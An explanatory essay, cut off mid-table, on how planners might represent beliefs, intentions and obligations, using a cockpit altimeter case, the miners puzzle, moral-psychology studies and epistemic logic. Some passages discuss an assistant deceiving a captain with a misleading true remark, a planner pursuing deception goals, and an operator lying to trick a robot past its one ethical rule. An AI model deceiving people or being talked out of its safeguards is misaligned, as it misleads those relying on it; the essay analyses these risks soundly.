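# How machines reason about ethically charged situations, and why they need to represent beliefs, intentions and obligations

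## What a planner does, and what makes a situation ethically charged

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that develops planners, which are programs that take a starting state, a goal and a set of possible actions, and search for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. Machine ethics, a neighbouring field, studies how to make machines behave acceptably towards people. The two fields overlap when a plan can hurt or wrong somebody. In *Toward a general logicist methodology for engineering ethically correct robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) expected that people would eventually call on machines to make "ethically charged decisions", and gave the example of hospital robots that administer medicines and perform surgery.

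In settings like these, whether an action is right may depend on what people believe, what they are trying to do and what they owe to others. Some researchers in logic and robotics argue that a planner should therefore represent these things explicitly, as stored statements that the program can inspect, reason from and report, such as "the captain believes the altitude is 3,000 feet". A planner can do quite a lot without such statements, and judging the argument requires knowing how much.

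### States, actions and search

*A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, 2017) begins with a father who has ordered a birthday present for his daughter. The present is at the post office, and he needs it at home and wrapped by the next day. In this kind of planning, a state is a list of the facts that hold at one moment. In the starting state, the father is at home and the present is at the post office. Anything missing from the list counts as false. The goal is a condition on states, here that the father is at home, he has the present, and it is wrapped. His plan is to go to the post office, pick up the present, go home and wrap it.

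To find those steps, a program needs a description of when each action is possible and what it changes. The classic format for this description comes from STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, which Nilsson and Fikes (1970) designed for a robot that moved around and pushed boxes. A STRIPS action has a name, preconditions and effects. The preconditions are the facts that must hold before the action can happen, and the effects are the facts that the action adds to the state or deletes from it. For example, going home requires that the father be at the post office. It deletes "the father is at the post office" and adds "the father is at home".

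A planner also has to handle the facts that an action does not change. When the father drives home, the other parcels stay where they were, but a program cannot infer this unless its designer provides for it. An earlier problem solver by Green needed special axioms for the facts that each action left unchanged. Nilsson and Fikes instead described each action only by what it changes, and their program treats every other fact as unchanged. This convention saves a great deal of work, but if the designer leaves an effect out of the description, the planner will plan as though the effect did not exist.

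Given these descriptions, planning means finding a path. Each state is a point, each action is an arrow from one point to another, and a plan is a route from the starting point to any point where the goal holds. The search is difficult because there can be so many states. If the father has to fetch several parcels, each of which may be at home or at the post office, every extra parcel doubles the number of states, so twenty parcels give more than a million. The length of the plan grows only in proportion to the number of parcels. Practical planners therefore use heuristics, rules of thumb that steer the search towards promising states and leave most of the others unexplored.

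STRIPS compared the current state with the goal, picked an action that would remove a difference between them, and then treated that action's unmet preconditions as a new, smaller goal. To wrap the present, the father must be holding it, and to pick it up he must be at the post office, so he first has to go there. All of this search happens in a model. Nilsson and Fikes distinguished applying an action's description during the search from running the routine that moves the robot. The distinction matters for ethics because a program can examine a terrible plan and reject it before anything has moved.

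### The captain and the altimeter

In an invented case, a captain is descending through cloud towards an airport. The altimeter works out height from air pressure, and it reads correctly only if the crew dials in the current local pressure. The right setting is 29.90 inches of mercury, but the captain has dialled in 30.90. Setting the pressure one inch too high makes the altimeter read 1,000 feet too high, according to the FAA's *Barometric Altimeter Errors and Setting Procedures*, guidance from the US aviation regulator. The altimeter therefore shows 3,000 feet when the aircraft is at about 2,000. The lowest safe altitude in the area is 2,500 feet. A machine assistant on board has the true altitude from satellite navigation, and it can warn the captain, take control or do nothing.

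An error of this kind occurred on 23 May 2022. According to *Altimeter Setting Procedures*, an aviation-safety reference page, air traffic control gave the crew of an Airbus A320 a wrong pressure setting, and the aircraft came within six feet of the ground without the crew realising it.

Two of the assistant's options look like this in STRIPS form, with only physical facts allowed:

```
ACTION:   Warn(assistant, captain)
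PRECOND:  BelowMinimum(aircraft) and Flying(captain)
EFFECT:   Sounded(warning)

ACTION:   TakeControl(assistant, captain)
PRECOND:  BelowMinimum(aircraft) and Flying(captain)
EFFECT:   Flying(assistant) and not Flying(captain)
```

Suppose there is also a climbing action, which requires that the assistant be flying and brings the aircraft back above the minimum. Doing nothing is the empty plan, so it needs no description. The goal is for the aircraft not to be below the minimum.

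The planner will immediately find one solution, which is to take control and then climb. It will not find the obvious one, warning the captain, because nothing in the description connects a sound in the cockpit with a change of altitude. In a real cockpit, a warning works because the captain hears it, stops trusting the altimeter and decides to climb, but this planner has no facts about the captain's mind. The designer could add "the aircraft is no longer below the minimum" to the effects of a warning, but that would be accurate only for some captains.

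In one version of the flight, the captain trusts the altimeter and mistakenly thinks she has 500 feet to spare. In another, she has noticed the wrong setting but not yet corrected it. She knows the aircraft is at 2,000 feet and is descending on purpose to get below the cloud and find the runway by eye. Her decision to fly below the minimum may be sound or reckless, but the mistaken captain never made that decision.

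The physical facts on the planner's list are the same on both flights: the altitude, the dial setting, the reading, the rate of descent and the hands on the controls. So are the goal and the available actions. A planner uses only these inputs, so it will treat the mistaken captain and the deliberate one the same way. A faster computer or a better heuristic would not help, because the inputs don't include the difference between the two captains.

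One reasonable objection is that a planner could store physical evidence of what people know and intend. The deliberate captain may have glanced at the satellite display or told the controller what she was doing, and the planner could record those events as physical facts. Any real assistant would have to work from such evidence. But a glance at the display matters here only because it suggests what the captain knows. A planner that cannot represent knowledge needs a separate rule for each piece of evidence ("if the captain has looked at the display, do not take control"), and the designer must reason about beliefs in advance to write each rule. That may be good enough when the relevant pieces of evidence are few and the designer has foreseen them all. The case for explicit representation therefore rests on situations where there are many of them or the designer has not foreseen them all.

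### Belief, knowledge, intention and obligation

A belief is something a person takes to be true and is prepared to act on, whether or not it is true. The mistaken captain believes she is at 3,000 feet.

Knowledge is stricter than belief, because what a person knows has to be true and the person must have grounds that rule out the alternatives. In Bolander's version, which suits a computer, an agent knows a fact if it holds in every state the agent cannot rule out. If the father has no idea which of two post offices has the parcel, two states remain open to him. He knows that the parcel is at one of the two offices, because that is true in both states, but he does not know that it is at the first, because that is true in only one. The mistaken captain, however confident, does not know that she is at 3,000 feet, because she is actually at a different altitude.

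An intention is a commitment to do something, usually as a way of achieving something else. It is more than a wish, and it differs from a prediction. A captain may foresee that a steep descent will frighten the passengers without intending to frighten them. Pollack's *A Model of Plan Inference That Distinguishes Between the Beliefs of Actors and Observers* (1986) examines the close link between intention and belief. It separates two senses of the word "plan": a data structure, which is what STRIPS produces, and a state of mind. In Pollack's example, a person plans to telephone the hospital to ask how Kathy is feeling, unaware that the hospital has already discharged her. The person has a plan even though it will fail. On Pollack's analysis, to have a plan is to believe that one can carry out certain acts and that they will bring about the goal, and to intend to do them for that purpose.

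Pollack wrote about programs that answer users' questions. Earlier ones were built on the assumption that the user and the program had the same beliefs about what actions would achieve, and they had no principled way to respond to a user whose plan rested on a mistake. In one of her examples, a user wants to stop Tom from reading a mail file and asks how to restrict access to it, but Tom is the system manager and file permissions do not apply to him. A helpful answer has to start from the user's false belief that permissions would stop Tom, because only that belief explains the question. The altimeter assistant faces the same problem. If it interprets the descent using its own figure for the altitude, it will wrongly conclude that the captain means to fly at 2,000 feet, when she means to stay above 2,500 and mistakenly believes that she is doing so.

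An obligation is what an agent ought to do in given circumstances, under a stated rule or principle. If the rule is that an assistant must tell the crew when the aircraft is dangerously low, then this assistant has an obligation to warn the captain. If it stays silent, it still has the obligation and has breached it. An obligation therefore differs from a precondition in STRIPS, which no plan can break because an action is unavailable when its preconditions fail. It also differs from a goal, which describes the state the planner is trying to reach, because an agent can have an obligation that does nothing to bring its goal closer.

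### What "ethically charged" adds

A situation is ethically charged when an available action could wrong or harm someone, or could breach or fulfil a duty. Even the birthday errand can be ethically charged. In Bolander's version, a person can pick up an object whenever the two are in the same place and the person isn't already holding it, regardless of who owns it. If the father's goal were to have any wrapped gift at home, a planner could just as well have him take the neighbour's parcel off the counter as his own.

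The planner would be working correctly, because a solution to a classical planning problem is any sequence of actions that ends in a goal state, and this one does. An ethically charged problem also requires checking what the plan does to people on the way to the goal and whether it breaks any duty. Some of this is easy to add, since the designer can include facts about ownership and make them a precondition. Other parts are harder because they depend on what the agent believes. Someone who picks up the neighbour's parcel thinking it is their own has made a mistake, while someone who knows whose it is may be committing theft, even though the movements are identical.

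The philosopher James Moor gave the field its usual terms for how a machine might come to pass such a test. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), restated a distinction that he had first published in 2006. An implicit ethical agent is a machine whose designers have built ethical considerations, typically about safety, into the way it works. His examples include the devices that warn pilots when an aircraft is near the ground. Such a device contains no principle about protecting life; its designers had the principle, and the device has a reflex. An explicit ethical agent has general principles and applies them to the situation in front of it, working out a reasonable resolution when they conflict. Moor's phrase for this is acting "from ethics, not merely according to ethics". (His other two kinds lie at the extremes: anything whose actions have ethical consequences, down to a digital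 watch that makes its owner punctual, and full ethical agents such as normal adult humans, with consciousness and free will.)

*Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning* (Dennis, 2021) describes an explicit agent, an autonomous aircraft that holds a ranked list of ethical concerns and uses it to compare plans. In one scenario, continuing risks a collision with a manned aircraft, turning right damages the autonomous aircraft and risks hitting people, and turning left damages the autonomous aircraft and airport hardware, so it turns left.

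Machines of this second sort are still uncommon. Czyszczoń (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, judges that most current applications, from autonomous vehicles to content filters, are better seen as implicit agents, and that explicit ones remain largely a research programme. This is an informed opinion based on conceptual analysis, not a count of deployed systems.

Explicit principles alone do not solve the problem of the two captains. From a ranking of harms, the assistant can tell that a crash is worse than an insult to the captain's authority, but not which captain is flying. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* (Briggs, 2012) describes a thought experiment about a robot whose only ethical rule is not to knock down a tower of soda cans that does not belong to its operator. A perfect ethical reasoner is trivial to build for a single rule, but the operator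 can still trick the robot into breaking it. If the robot believes whatever the operator tells it, he can say that its sensor is faulty and that the forbidden red tower is really green. If it trusts its own sensors instead, he can say that the owner has given him the tower. Briggs then has the robot stop believing anyone who orders a forbidden act. This defeats the trickster but makes the robot useless to an honest user who forgot which tower was which and cannot get it to listen to an explanation.

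The robot has no way to tell a wrongful order from a mistaken one. To do so, according to Briggs, it would have to establish that the operator knows the rule, realises that the command will bring the tower down, and still wants it carried out. Similarly, the assistant in the cockpit would have to find out whether the captain knows that the minimum is 2,500 feet, realises that the aircraft is below it, and still wants to descend.

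## Why the right action can depend on what people believe and intend

The two captains make it plausible that a planner sometimes has to take account of what a person believes. What it needs in order to do so is a separate question, on which three claims are easily confused. The weakest is that the planner needs information about mental states, so that what it does varies somehow with what people believe and intend. A stronger claim is that it needs to represent mental states explicitly, as stored statements. The strongest is that it needs a logic for them, meaning a formal language with rules of inference. From "the captain believes she is above 2,500 feet" and "the captain believes that aircraft above 2,500 feet are clear of the hills", the program could then conclude that she believes she is clear of the hills.

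Four arguments bear on these claims, and some support broader conclusions than others. The first starts from the agent's own limited evidence, the second from the difference between mistaken and malicious people, the third from wrongs such as deception, and the fourth from the need to predict what others will do.

### Acting on incomplete evidence

Ten miners are together in one of two shafts, A or B, and the rescuers do not know which. Flood water is coming, and the rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. Blocking the miners' shaft saves all ten, but blocking the other drowns them all. If the rescuers block neither, both shafts fill halfway and one miner dies. Kolodny and MacFarlane made this puzzle well known in *Ifs and Oughts* (2010). They took it from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who credited Donald Regan.

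| Action | Miners in A | Miners in B | Average saved at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

If p is the probability that the miners are in A, blocking A saves 10p miners on average and blocking B saves 10(1 − p). Blocking neither saves nine, so blocking A is better only when p is above 0.9. At even odds, the rescuers should leave both shafts open. If a fairly reliable message then raises p to 0.95, they should block A, even though only their beliefs about where the miners are have changed.

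Philosophers disagree about what this shows. Objectivists hold that an agent ought to do whatever is best in light of all the facts, even unknown ones. They therefore think leaving both shafts open is wrong, because blocking the right one would save everybody. Kolodny and MacFarlane object that this "ought" is no use to somebody who is trying to decide. G. E. Moore's answer was that people may be justified in saying they ought to do an act if it is probably the best one. But that can't justify leaving both shafts open, which the rescuers know is not the best act. The answer also fails for a driver at a blind intersection on a country road. Very probably no car is coming, so speeding through is very probably the best act in light of all the facts, but the driver should still slow down.

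The rival view, subjectivism, holds that what an agent ought to do depends on what the agent knows. It gives the right verdict on the miners but has difficulty explaining advice. Suppose an adviser who knows where the miners are tells the rescuers, "No, you ought to block shaft A." If "ought" concerned only the rescuers' evidence, the adviser would be wrong to correct them, since they had already worked out what their evidence supported.

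If "ought" had one sense based on the full facts and another based on the agent's evidence, the adviser and the rescuers would be using it differently and would not actually disagree. Two senses may also not be enough. In another version of the case, the adviser does not know where the miners are but knows that a clay wall will give way, so that blocking A is now the option that guarantees nine survivors. The advice to block A is then based on neither the full facts nor the rescuers' evidence. Kolodny and MacFarlane's own, drastic solution is to deny that one may always infer Q from P and "if P, then Q" when the "if" is the ordinary one.

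Andrić (2013), in *The Case of the Miners*, thinks none of this is necessary. Even if the rescuers guess A and are right, they have exposed ten people to an irresponsible risk, and they would still judge so afterwards, knowing all the facts. Saving all ten would have been the best outcome, but that is different from what anyone ought to have done. Andrić admits that the case of Oedipus supports the opposing view, since Oedipus acted on the best evidence he had but judged his acts wrong when he discovered who his parents were. *Perspectivism and the Argument from Guidance* concludes that objectivists can accept that an "ought" should guide action, so subjectivists can't win the debate with that point alone. According to *Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, Parfit advised using separate senses of "wrong" for the facts, the agent's beliefs and the available evidence.

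A designer doesn't need to wait for the dispute to end, because whatever makes an act right, a program can choose only on the evidence it has. Aiming for the act most likely to be objectively best would be a bad policy. Blocking A has an even chance of being best and blocking neither has no chance, so a program that followed this policy would risk ten lives.

Still, the puzzle supports only the modest claim that the program has to track its own uncertainty, which it can do with the single number p and no stored statement about belief. (In some logics of obligation, though, a duty arises only once the agent knows the relevant fact.) A machine that advises someone else must also keep that person's evidence separate from its own. The mistaken captain's descent, for example, is sensible given her evidence but dangerous given the assistant's. It also matters whether she trusts the assistant. As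 Kolodny and MacFarlane point out, rescuers who suspect the adviser of malice might take "block A" as a sign that the miners are in B.

### Mistaken people and malicious ones

The robot in Briggs's soda-can thought experiment has only one ethical rule, so any misbehaviour must come from the information it works with. Lies fool the robot later in the thought experiment, but the first model, M1, fails without anyone lying to it. It refuses the order "knock down the red tower", so the operator steers it in front of the tower and tells it to go straight. It then drives into the cans, because nobody has given it a rule connecting forward motion with falling towers.

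The programmer can add that rule, but the red tower might also be hidden behind another one, or a neighbouring tower might topple into it. Once the robot can carry, throw and repaint things, the list of rules has no obvious end. Briggs treats this as a form of the frame problem. STRIPS deals only with the narrow version, which is how to record what an action leaves unchanged. The broader version, which Briggs takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is how to find the consequences that matter among the countless ones that do not. Dennett imagined a series of robots. One missed an obvious implication of its action, the next was too busy drawing irrelevant conclusions to act, and the last failed to act because it was busy listing the conclusions it had decided to ignore.

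A robot that checked every way an operator might misuse it would be paralysed in the same way. Briggs imagines an armed robot working through millions of possible tricks by its own side while the enemy attacks. He considers two remedies from the roboticist Ron Arkin. One lets a human override the ethical controls and records who did it. The other is a "guilt" counter that makes the robot more cautious after each violation. Briggs suggests adding a measure of trust in the operator to determine how thoroughly the robot checks each command. This model of the operator would help limit the frame problem, provided the robot could work out whom to trust.

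The later models show how hard that is. Those Briggs calls "gullible idiots" accept the operator's lies, while the one he calls a "paranoid skeptic" stops listening to honest users. He proposes that the robot discuss the order with the user. When told to go straight, the robot replies that this would knock down the red tower, and an honest user apologises and withdraws the order. Briggs concedes that this is circular, because the robot must judge whether a person is trustworthy partly from that person's own statements. He compares the problem to that of a doctor whose patient asks for painkillers and may be in pain, unaware of the risks or addicted.

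Nobody ran this as an experiment, and Briggs designed each trick to defeat the previous robot. The start of the conversation also requires no model of the operator, since a fixed rule, "announce the forbidden consequence and wait", would be enough for a forgetful user. That rule is no longer enough when the operator answers that the owner has given him the tower. The robot then has to compare the possibility that he believes what he is saying with the possibility that he is lying to get his way. It needs to store both accounts in some form to compare them, test them with further questions and report its reasons. This moderately supports explicit representation.

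There is good evidence that people draw the distinction Briggs wants. In *The neural basis of the interaction between theory of mind and moral judgment*, Young, Cushman and colleagues (2007) asked whether the basis of criminality is causing harm or acting in the belief that one will cause it. They varied belief and outcome independently to separate the two. Tsoi (2018) describes the four resulting kinds of story: intentional harm, attempted harm, accidental harm and a neutral act. In one scenario, if Grace puts poison in someone's coffee thinking it is sugar, the harm is accidental. In the version that Young and Waytz (2013) recount, Grace spoons in sugar from a container labelled "toxic", believing the label. Participants in such studies judge how permissible the act was or how much blame she deserves.

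Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, divided the agent's mental state further, into what she believed would happen and what she wanted to happen. In one setting, Jenny is welding a piece of metal that her partner is holding. The versions differ in whether she thinks the heat will burn her partner's hand, whether she wants it to, and whether it does. Cushman wrote all eight combinations for each of eight settings, making 64 stories. Each volunteer on a research website read eight of them, and 160 people answered each question. The table gives the share of the variability in average ratings that each factor explained within a setting.

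| Question | Belief | Desire | Whether harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Outcomes barely affect whether people call an act wrong, but they considerably affect blame and punishment. In a further experiment, Jenny's partner always got burned, either by Jenny or by picking up a different piece of hot metal. Whether Jenny caused the burn explained 56% of the variability in blame but only 6% in wrongness. Oddly, when Jenny tried and failed to burn her partner, people blamed her less if the partner got burned some other way than if nobody got hurt. Cushman infers that people judge through two processes. In one, they start from a harm and look for its cause, and in the other, they start from an act and consider the mental state behind it.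 As further support, he cites brain imaging by Young and colleagues, who found signs of mental conflict specifically in cases of accidental harm, where the two processes should lead to different judgments.

The percentages depend on how sharp a contrast each story drew, so they are not universal weights. The stories also stated what Jenny believed, which nobody does for a machine, and a survey of judgments does not establish what is right. In *Mental states*, a review of the field, Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) report that the role of intentions also varies with culture. In one study, people in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine gave intentions more weight than people in eight small-scale societies did, though context mattered everywhere. Designers can still take a warning from Cushman's results about which question to ask. A planner choosing among acts has to judge what is permissible,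 and training it on records of punishment would teach it to give much more weight to how things happened to turn out.

### Wrongs that lie in what someone is left believing

Suppose the assistant tells the mistaken captain that her altimeter is working normally. This is true, since only the setting is wrong. But she will take it as confirmation that she is at 3,000 feet, and if the assistant chose the remark for that effect, it has deceived her. A rule against false statements would not prohibit the remark, because what makes it wrong is the belief it produces.

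Warnings raise the same difficulty. If a designer writes the duty as a physical act, such as "sound the alarm", the assistant fulfils it even if a radio call drowns out the alarm. A duty to make sure the captain knows remains unfulfilled until she does.

In *Social Planning for Trusted Autonomy*, Miller, Pearce and Sonenberg show how a planner can represent beliefs. They describe two unmanned vehicles and a human supervisor searching damaged buildings after an earthquake. One vehicle can send the message that a door is blocked. The preconditions are that the sender believes the door is blocked and believes that the recipient does not yet believe it. One effect is that the sender comes to believe that the recipient believes it too. In the STRIPS version of the cockpit warning, by contrast, the only effect was that a sound had occurred. A planner that models effects on belief can also have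 goals about belief, and Miller and colleagues include the goal that one agent believes something true while another is deceived into believing the opposite.

In one example, two fighter pilots attack a radar site, and deceiving the missile crew is part of their mission. Representing beliefs and intentions lets a planner pursue a deception as readily as avoid one, so the designer has to supply any rule against deceiving.

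Of the four arguments, this one gives the strongest support for explicit representation. Suppose a rule forbids leaving the captain with a false belief about her altitude. To check each candidate plan against that rule before acting, the program must represent her belief. Without such a check, a machine might still avoid deceiving people through luck or training, but it could not reject a plan because the plan would deceive someone.

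### Predicting what people will do

Plans also go wrong because other people act. If the assistant takes control and the captain, unaware of this, keeps steering for the descent, the two may steer against each other even though both want to land safely.

Miller and colleagues treat other agents' possible actions as possible outcomes of the planner's own action. The number of outcomes grows quickly. If two other people can each do five things, one action by the planner has 25 possible outcomes, and three rounds have 15,625. To manage this, the planner considers what the others are trying to achieve and examines their most plausible responses first. In noughts and crosses, a player considering a move that would leave the opponent an open line should first examine the opponent's move that completes it.

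Knowing the opponent's goal is enough in that game because both players can see the whole board. In the cockpit, both captains want to land safely, so to predict what the mistaken one will do after a warning, the assistant also needs to know what altitude she has in mind and whether she will believe a machine that contradicts her instruments. Miller and colleagues give an industrial example in which what people can see also matters. Robots painting an aircraft fuselage choose panels that the human inspectors can see, so that the inspectors can follow the work and decide what to check next. The example illustrates the approach but does not compare teams that model beliefs with teams that do not.

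To predict what a person will do, a machine needs information, but not necessarily an explicit record of the person's beliefs. A statistical model fitted to thousands of past flights might forecast the captain's response quite well without one. Explicit beliefs and goals become more useful when the situation is unlike anything in the data, because a program can combine them in new ways. If the captain thinks she has 500 feet to spare and wants to stay above the minimum altitude, the program can infer that she will continue descending for now.

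### How much of this calls for a logic

None of the four arguments shows on its own that a planner needs a logic. The best case for one comes from beliefs about beliefs. Miller and colleagues' two pilots must approach without using the radio, so each attacks only when he believes that the missile crew is deceived and that the other pilot believes this too. A plain list of such beliefs quickly grows long. With three parties and up to three levels of nesting, it has 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 possible entries for each fact. The entries must also be consistent with one another. If a program records that the crew believes the attack will come from the north, it should not also record that the crew believes it will not. Rules of inference keep the list consistent and save the designer from writing every entry by hand.

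Even so, the planner may not have to reason in a logic of belief. Miller and colleagues use such a logic to translate statements about belief into ordinary facts before planning begins, adding extra effects that keep the facts consistent. An existing planner can then find a plan without proving theorems about belief while the aircraft is descending.

### Doing without a model of the person

A machine might not need an explicit model of mental states. Suppose engineers train a policy, a learned rule that turns observations directly into actions, on many simulated descents. It may learn to hold back when the captain has just looked at the satellite display, because captains who did that usually recovered. Its behaviour would then vary with what she knows, even though it contains no statement about knowledge. On this objection, the machine needs information about mental states but not explicit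 representations of them. Neither the miners' case nor the argument from prediction rules this out. Language models are the obvious place to test it.

The argument for representing beliefs explicitly has to be that it helps people inspect and correct a machine. If a policy contains no identifiable representation of belief, an engineer can find out whether it leaves people deceived only by watching what it does, case by case, and good behaviour in the simulator may not carry over to unfamiliar cases. That is a serious drawback in a cockpit, but it does not show that a machine needs explicit representations to act well.

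Fixed rules may also be enough in a narrow job, and the law offers some support for this. Criminal courts usually have to establish the accused's mental state, but Kupfer and colleagues list many exceptions, known as strict liability, in which guilt requires little or no proof of it, such as drink-driving in England. Dog owners in many places used to escape liability for a first bite because it was assumed they could not have known the dog was dangerous, but many jurisdictions have since dropped that excuse. The usual reasons for strict liability are that mental states are hard to prove, that the person running the risk is best placed to prevent it, and, for some traffic and building offences, that gathering the evidence would cost more than a small fine justifies. The law more often requires proof of a mental state when a conviction would bring a long prison sentence.

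The analogy is imperfect, since a court assigns liability after the event and a planner chooses beforehand, but it suggests where fixed rules are useful. Warning both captains whenever the aircraft is below 2,500 feet is a good rule, because it lets the mistaken captain correct the error and only briefly annoys the one who is flying low deliberately. The assistant does not need to know which captain is flying unless the warning fails or there is no time to give one. It must then decide whether to take control from a captain who may know exactly what she is doing, and a fixed rule will be wrong for one of the two.

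At that point a wrong model of the captain could be worse than none. Briggs's paranoid robot went wrong this way because its model of people had only two settings, trust and distrust. Human beings have far better models, but they also misjudge each other in predictable ways. Kupfer and colleagues describe an experiment by Alicke about a driver who caused an accident while speeding home. People attributed worse states of mind to the driver, such as recklessness, when the purpose was to hide cocaine than when it was to hide an anniversary present. In another study they cite, strong political partisans in the United States gave less weight to a good excuse when the wrongdoer was from the other side. A machine that learned to read intentions from people's judgments could also learn these biases.

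The objection is strongest when the model can lead the machine to skip a precaution. If the assistant wrongly concludes that the captain is descending on purpose and gives no warning, the aircraft may hit a hill, whereas if it wrongly concludes that she is mistaken and warns her, she only hears something she already knew. A designer can therefore let the model add a warning or a question but never cancel one, and require much stronger evidence about the captain's state of mind before the assistant operates the controls.

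## How a machine represents and plans with beliefs

A program that models the captain needs a way to write down her beliefs. The natural first choice is first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements about things, their properties and their relations. In first-order logic, if two expressions name the same thing, a program may replace one with the other anywhere. The mistaken captain is flying at 2,000 feet, so "the aircraft's altitude" and "2,000 feet" name the same height. If the aircraft's altitude is below the minimum, then 2,000 feet is below the minimum.

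In a statement about what someone believes, replacing an expression with another that names the same thing can turn a truth into a falsehood. Suppose an aircraft is at 2,000 feet, but the captain believes that the aircraft's altitude is above 2,500 feet. Replacing "the aircraft's altitude" with "2,000 feet" gives "the captain believes that 2,000 feet is above 2,500 feet". That is false, because she knows that 2,000 is less than 2,500 but doesn't know that the aircraft is at 2,000 feet.

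Suppose the program also records that the captain believes 2,000 feet is not above 2,500 feet, and that nobody believes both a statement and its denial. These records now lead to a contradiction, from which first-order logic lets the program derive any statement, including "the aircraft is safe". Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, raise this objection against two earlier programs for reasoning about harmful side effects, neither of which gave belief and intention any special treatment.

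### The belief operator

The usual remedy is an operator that applies to a whole statement. B(agent, time, proposition) means that the agent believes the proposition at that time:

```
B(captain, t1, altitude > 2500)
B(assistant, t1, B(captain, t1, altitude > 2500))
```

The second line is a nested belief. It needs no additional operator because the proposition inside the belief operator can itself be about a belief. The time matters because people change their minds. The captain can believe at t1 that she is above 2,500 feet and at t2 that she is not, without contradicting herself.

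A program may still swap names inside the operator, but only when the agent believes they name the same thing. The captain believes her altitude is 3,000 feet, so the program can infer that she believes 3,000 feet is above 2,500.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use this notation in the deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC), a formal language from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute with operators for knowledge, belief, desire, intention and obligation. Their theorem prover, ShadowProver, blocks bad name replacements with a technique they call shadowing. Before running an ordinary first-order prover, it replaces each belief statement with a single opaque symbol, so the ordinary prover has no names to swap. ShadowProver then restores the statements, applies the special rules for belief, and repeats the process. According to Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, treating belief as an ordinary relation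 is faster but leads to contradictions, while encoding all the rules of belief in first-order logic is accurate but can be extremely slow.

### What belief means in terms of possible worlds

An operator has no meaning until we specify what follows from it. One long-established approach uses possible worlds, which are complete descriptions of how things might be. A person believes whatever is true in every world she considers possible. The actual world must be among those worlds for knowledge but not for belief, so the approach allows people to have false beliefs. It also explains why swapping two names for the same thing can fail inside a belief. In the captain's worlds, "the aircraft's altitude" refers to 3,000 feet, whatever the actual altitude is.

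Dynamic epistemic logic extends this to change. It describes an action as a set of events that might be taking place, each with a precondition and effects. People can be unsure which event has occurred, just as they can be unsure which world they are in. When an action happens, the program builds a new set of worlds by the rule that Bolander calls product update:

```
NEW WORLDS:  every pair (w, e) where world w meets the precondition of event e
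FACTS:       the facts of w, changed by the effects of e
CONFUSION:   an agent cannot tell (w, e) from (w', e') if the agent
             cannot tell w from w' and cannot tell e from e'
```

A captain is unsure whether her aircraft is below the minimum, so the model contains two worlds, LOW and HIGH, that she cannot tell apart. The assistant then announces that the aircraft is below the minimum. If everyone takes the announcement to be reliable, it is modelled as a single event whose precondition is that the aircraft is below the minimum. Only LOW meets this precondition, so the only world-event pair that remains is LOW with the announcement, and the captain now knows that the aircraft is below the minimum.

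The mistaken captain is harder to model. The actual world is LOW, but the only world she considers possible is HIGH. The announcement eliminates HIGH and leaves her with no possible worlds. In the model, she believes whatever is true in all of her possible worlds, so with none left she believes everything, including that she is both above and below 2,500 feet. Engesser, Herzig and Perrotin (2024), in *Towards Epistemic-Doxastic Planning with Observation and Revision*, point out that this problem is general, and that plain product update fails in this way when somebody with a false belief senses the truth. The defect is serious here because the mistaken captain is the person who most needs the warning.

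A standard fix is to rank the worlds by how plausible the person finds them. She then believes whatever is true in the most plausible worlds that remain. The mistaken captain has both worlds in her model but ranks HIGH above LOW.

| Moment | Worlds she has not ruled out | What she believes |
|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | HIGH (more plausible), LOW | She is above 2,500 feet |
| After a warning she fully trusts | LOW | She is below 2,500 feet |
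| After a warning she half trusts | LOW with a working assistant; LOW with a faulty one; HIGH with a faulty one | Depends on how she ranks the three |

The last row comes from adding a second event, in which a faulty assistant gives the warning at any height. Two worlds and two events make four pairs, but HIGH cannot pair with a working assistant because the precondition fails, which leaves three. Her belief then depends on whether she finds a wrong altimeter setting more plausible than a faulty assistant. The designer has to supply this ranking because the three pairs do not determine it.

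The captain may also fail to hear the warning. Bolander models a private telephone call by adding an event in which nothing happens. The two people on the call know it took place, while everybody else believes that nothing happened. The same method can represent a warning drowned out by a radio call, which leaves the captain as mistaken as before. If the assistant doesn't know whether she heard the warning, its own model must include both possibilities.

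### What belief means in terms of rules

DCEC does without possible worlds. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord take the meaning of an operator to lie in the rules for reasoning with it, much as one could explain "and" by saying that "P and Q" allows one to infer P. The central rule for belief is that an agent believes what follows from its beliefs. In the simplest case:

```
FROM:   B(a, t, P)   and   B(a, t, if P then Q)
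INFER:  B(a, t, Q)
```

The earlier inference that the captain believes she is clear of the hills relies on this rule. The possible-worlds account gives the same rule, because if P and "if P then Q" are true in all of her worlds, then so is Q.

The rule is too strong for real people. Suppose the captain heard the controller give the pressure as 29.90, remembers dialling in 30.90, and learned in training that an error of one inch shifts the reading by 1,000 feet. It follows that her altimeter is wrong, so under the rule she already believes it is. But a real captain may not have put the three facts together. An assistant that relied on the rule would then conclude that she didn't need a warning when she did. The rule also implies that everyone believes every mathematical theorem that follows from axioms they accept.

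A designer can limit how many steps of inference the program ascribes to a person, but then has to guess how many steps she has actually made. In the cockpit, it is safer to use these inferences to predict what she might work out, and never as a reason to withhold information from her.

### Sally, Anne and the marble

Psychologists use a short story to test whether children can reason about false beliefs. Sally puts a marble in a basket and goes for a walk. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The children are asked where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The right answer is the basket. Children under four often find this difficult, as do older autistic children.

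For a program, the difficulty is to change the marble's position without changing Sally's belief about it. Engesser and colleagues do this by asking two questions about each person and each fact. Does the person have a true belief about it? And does the person have what they call a mere belief, one that does not rest on current observation? The answers give four possibilities:

| | Mere belief | No mere belief |
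|---|---|---|
| **True belief** | Lucky belief | Observation |
| **No true belief** | False belief | No belief |

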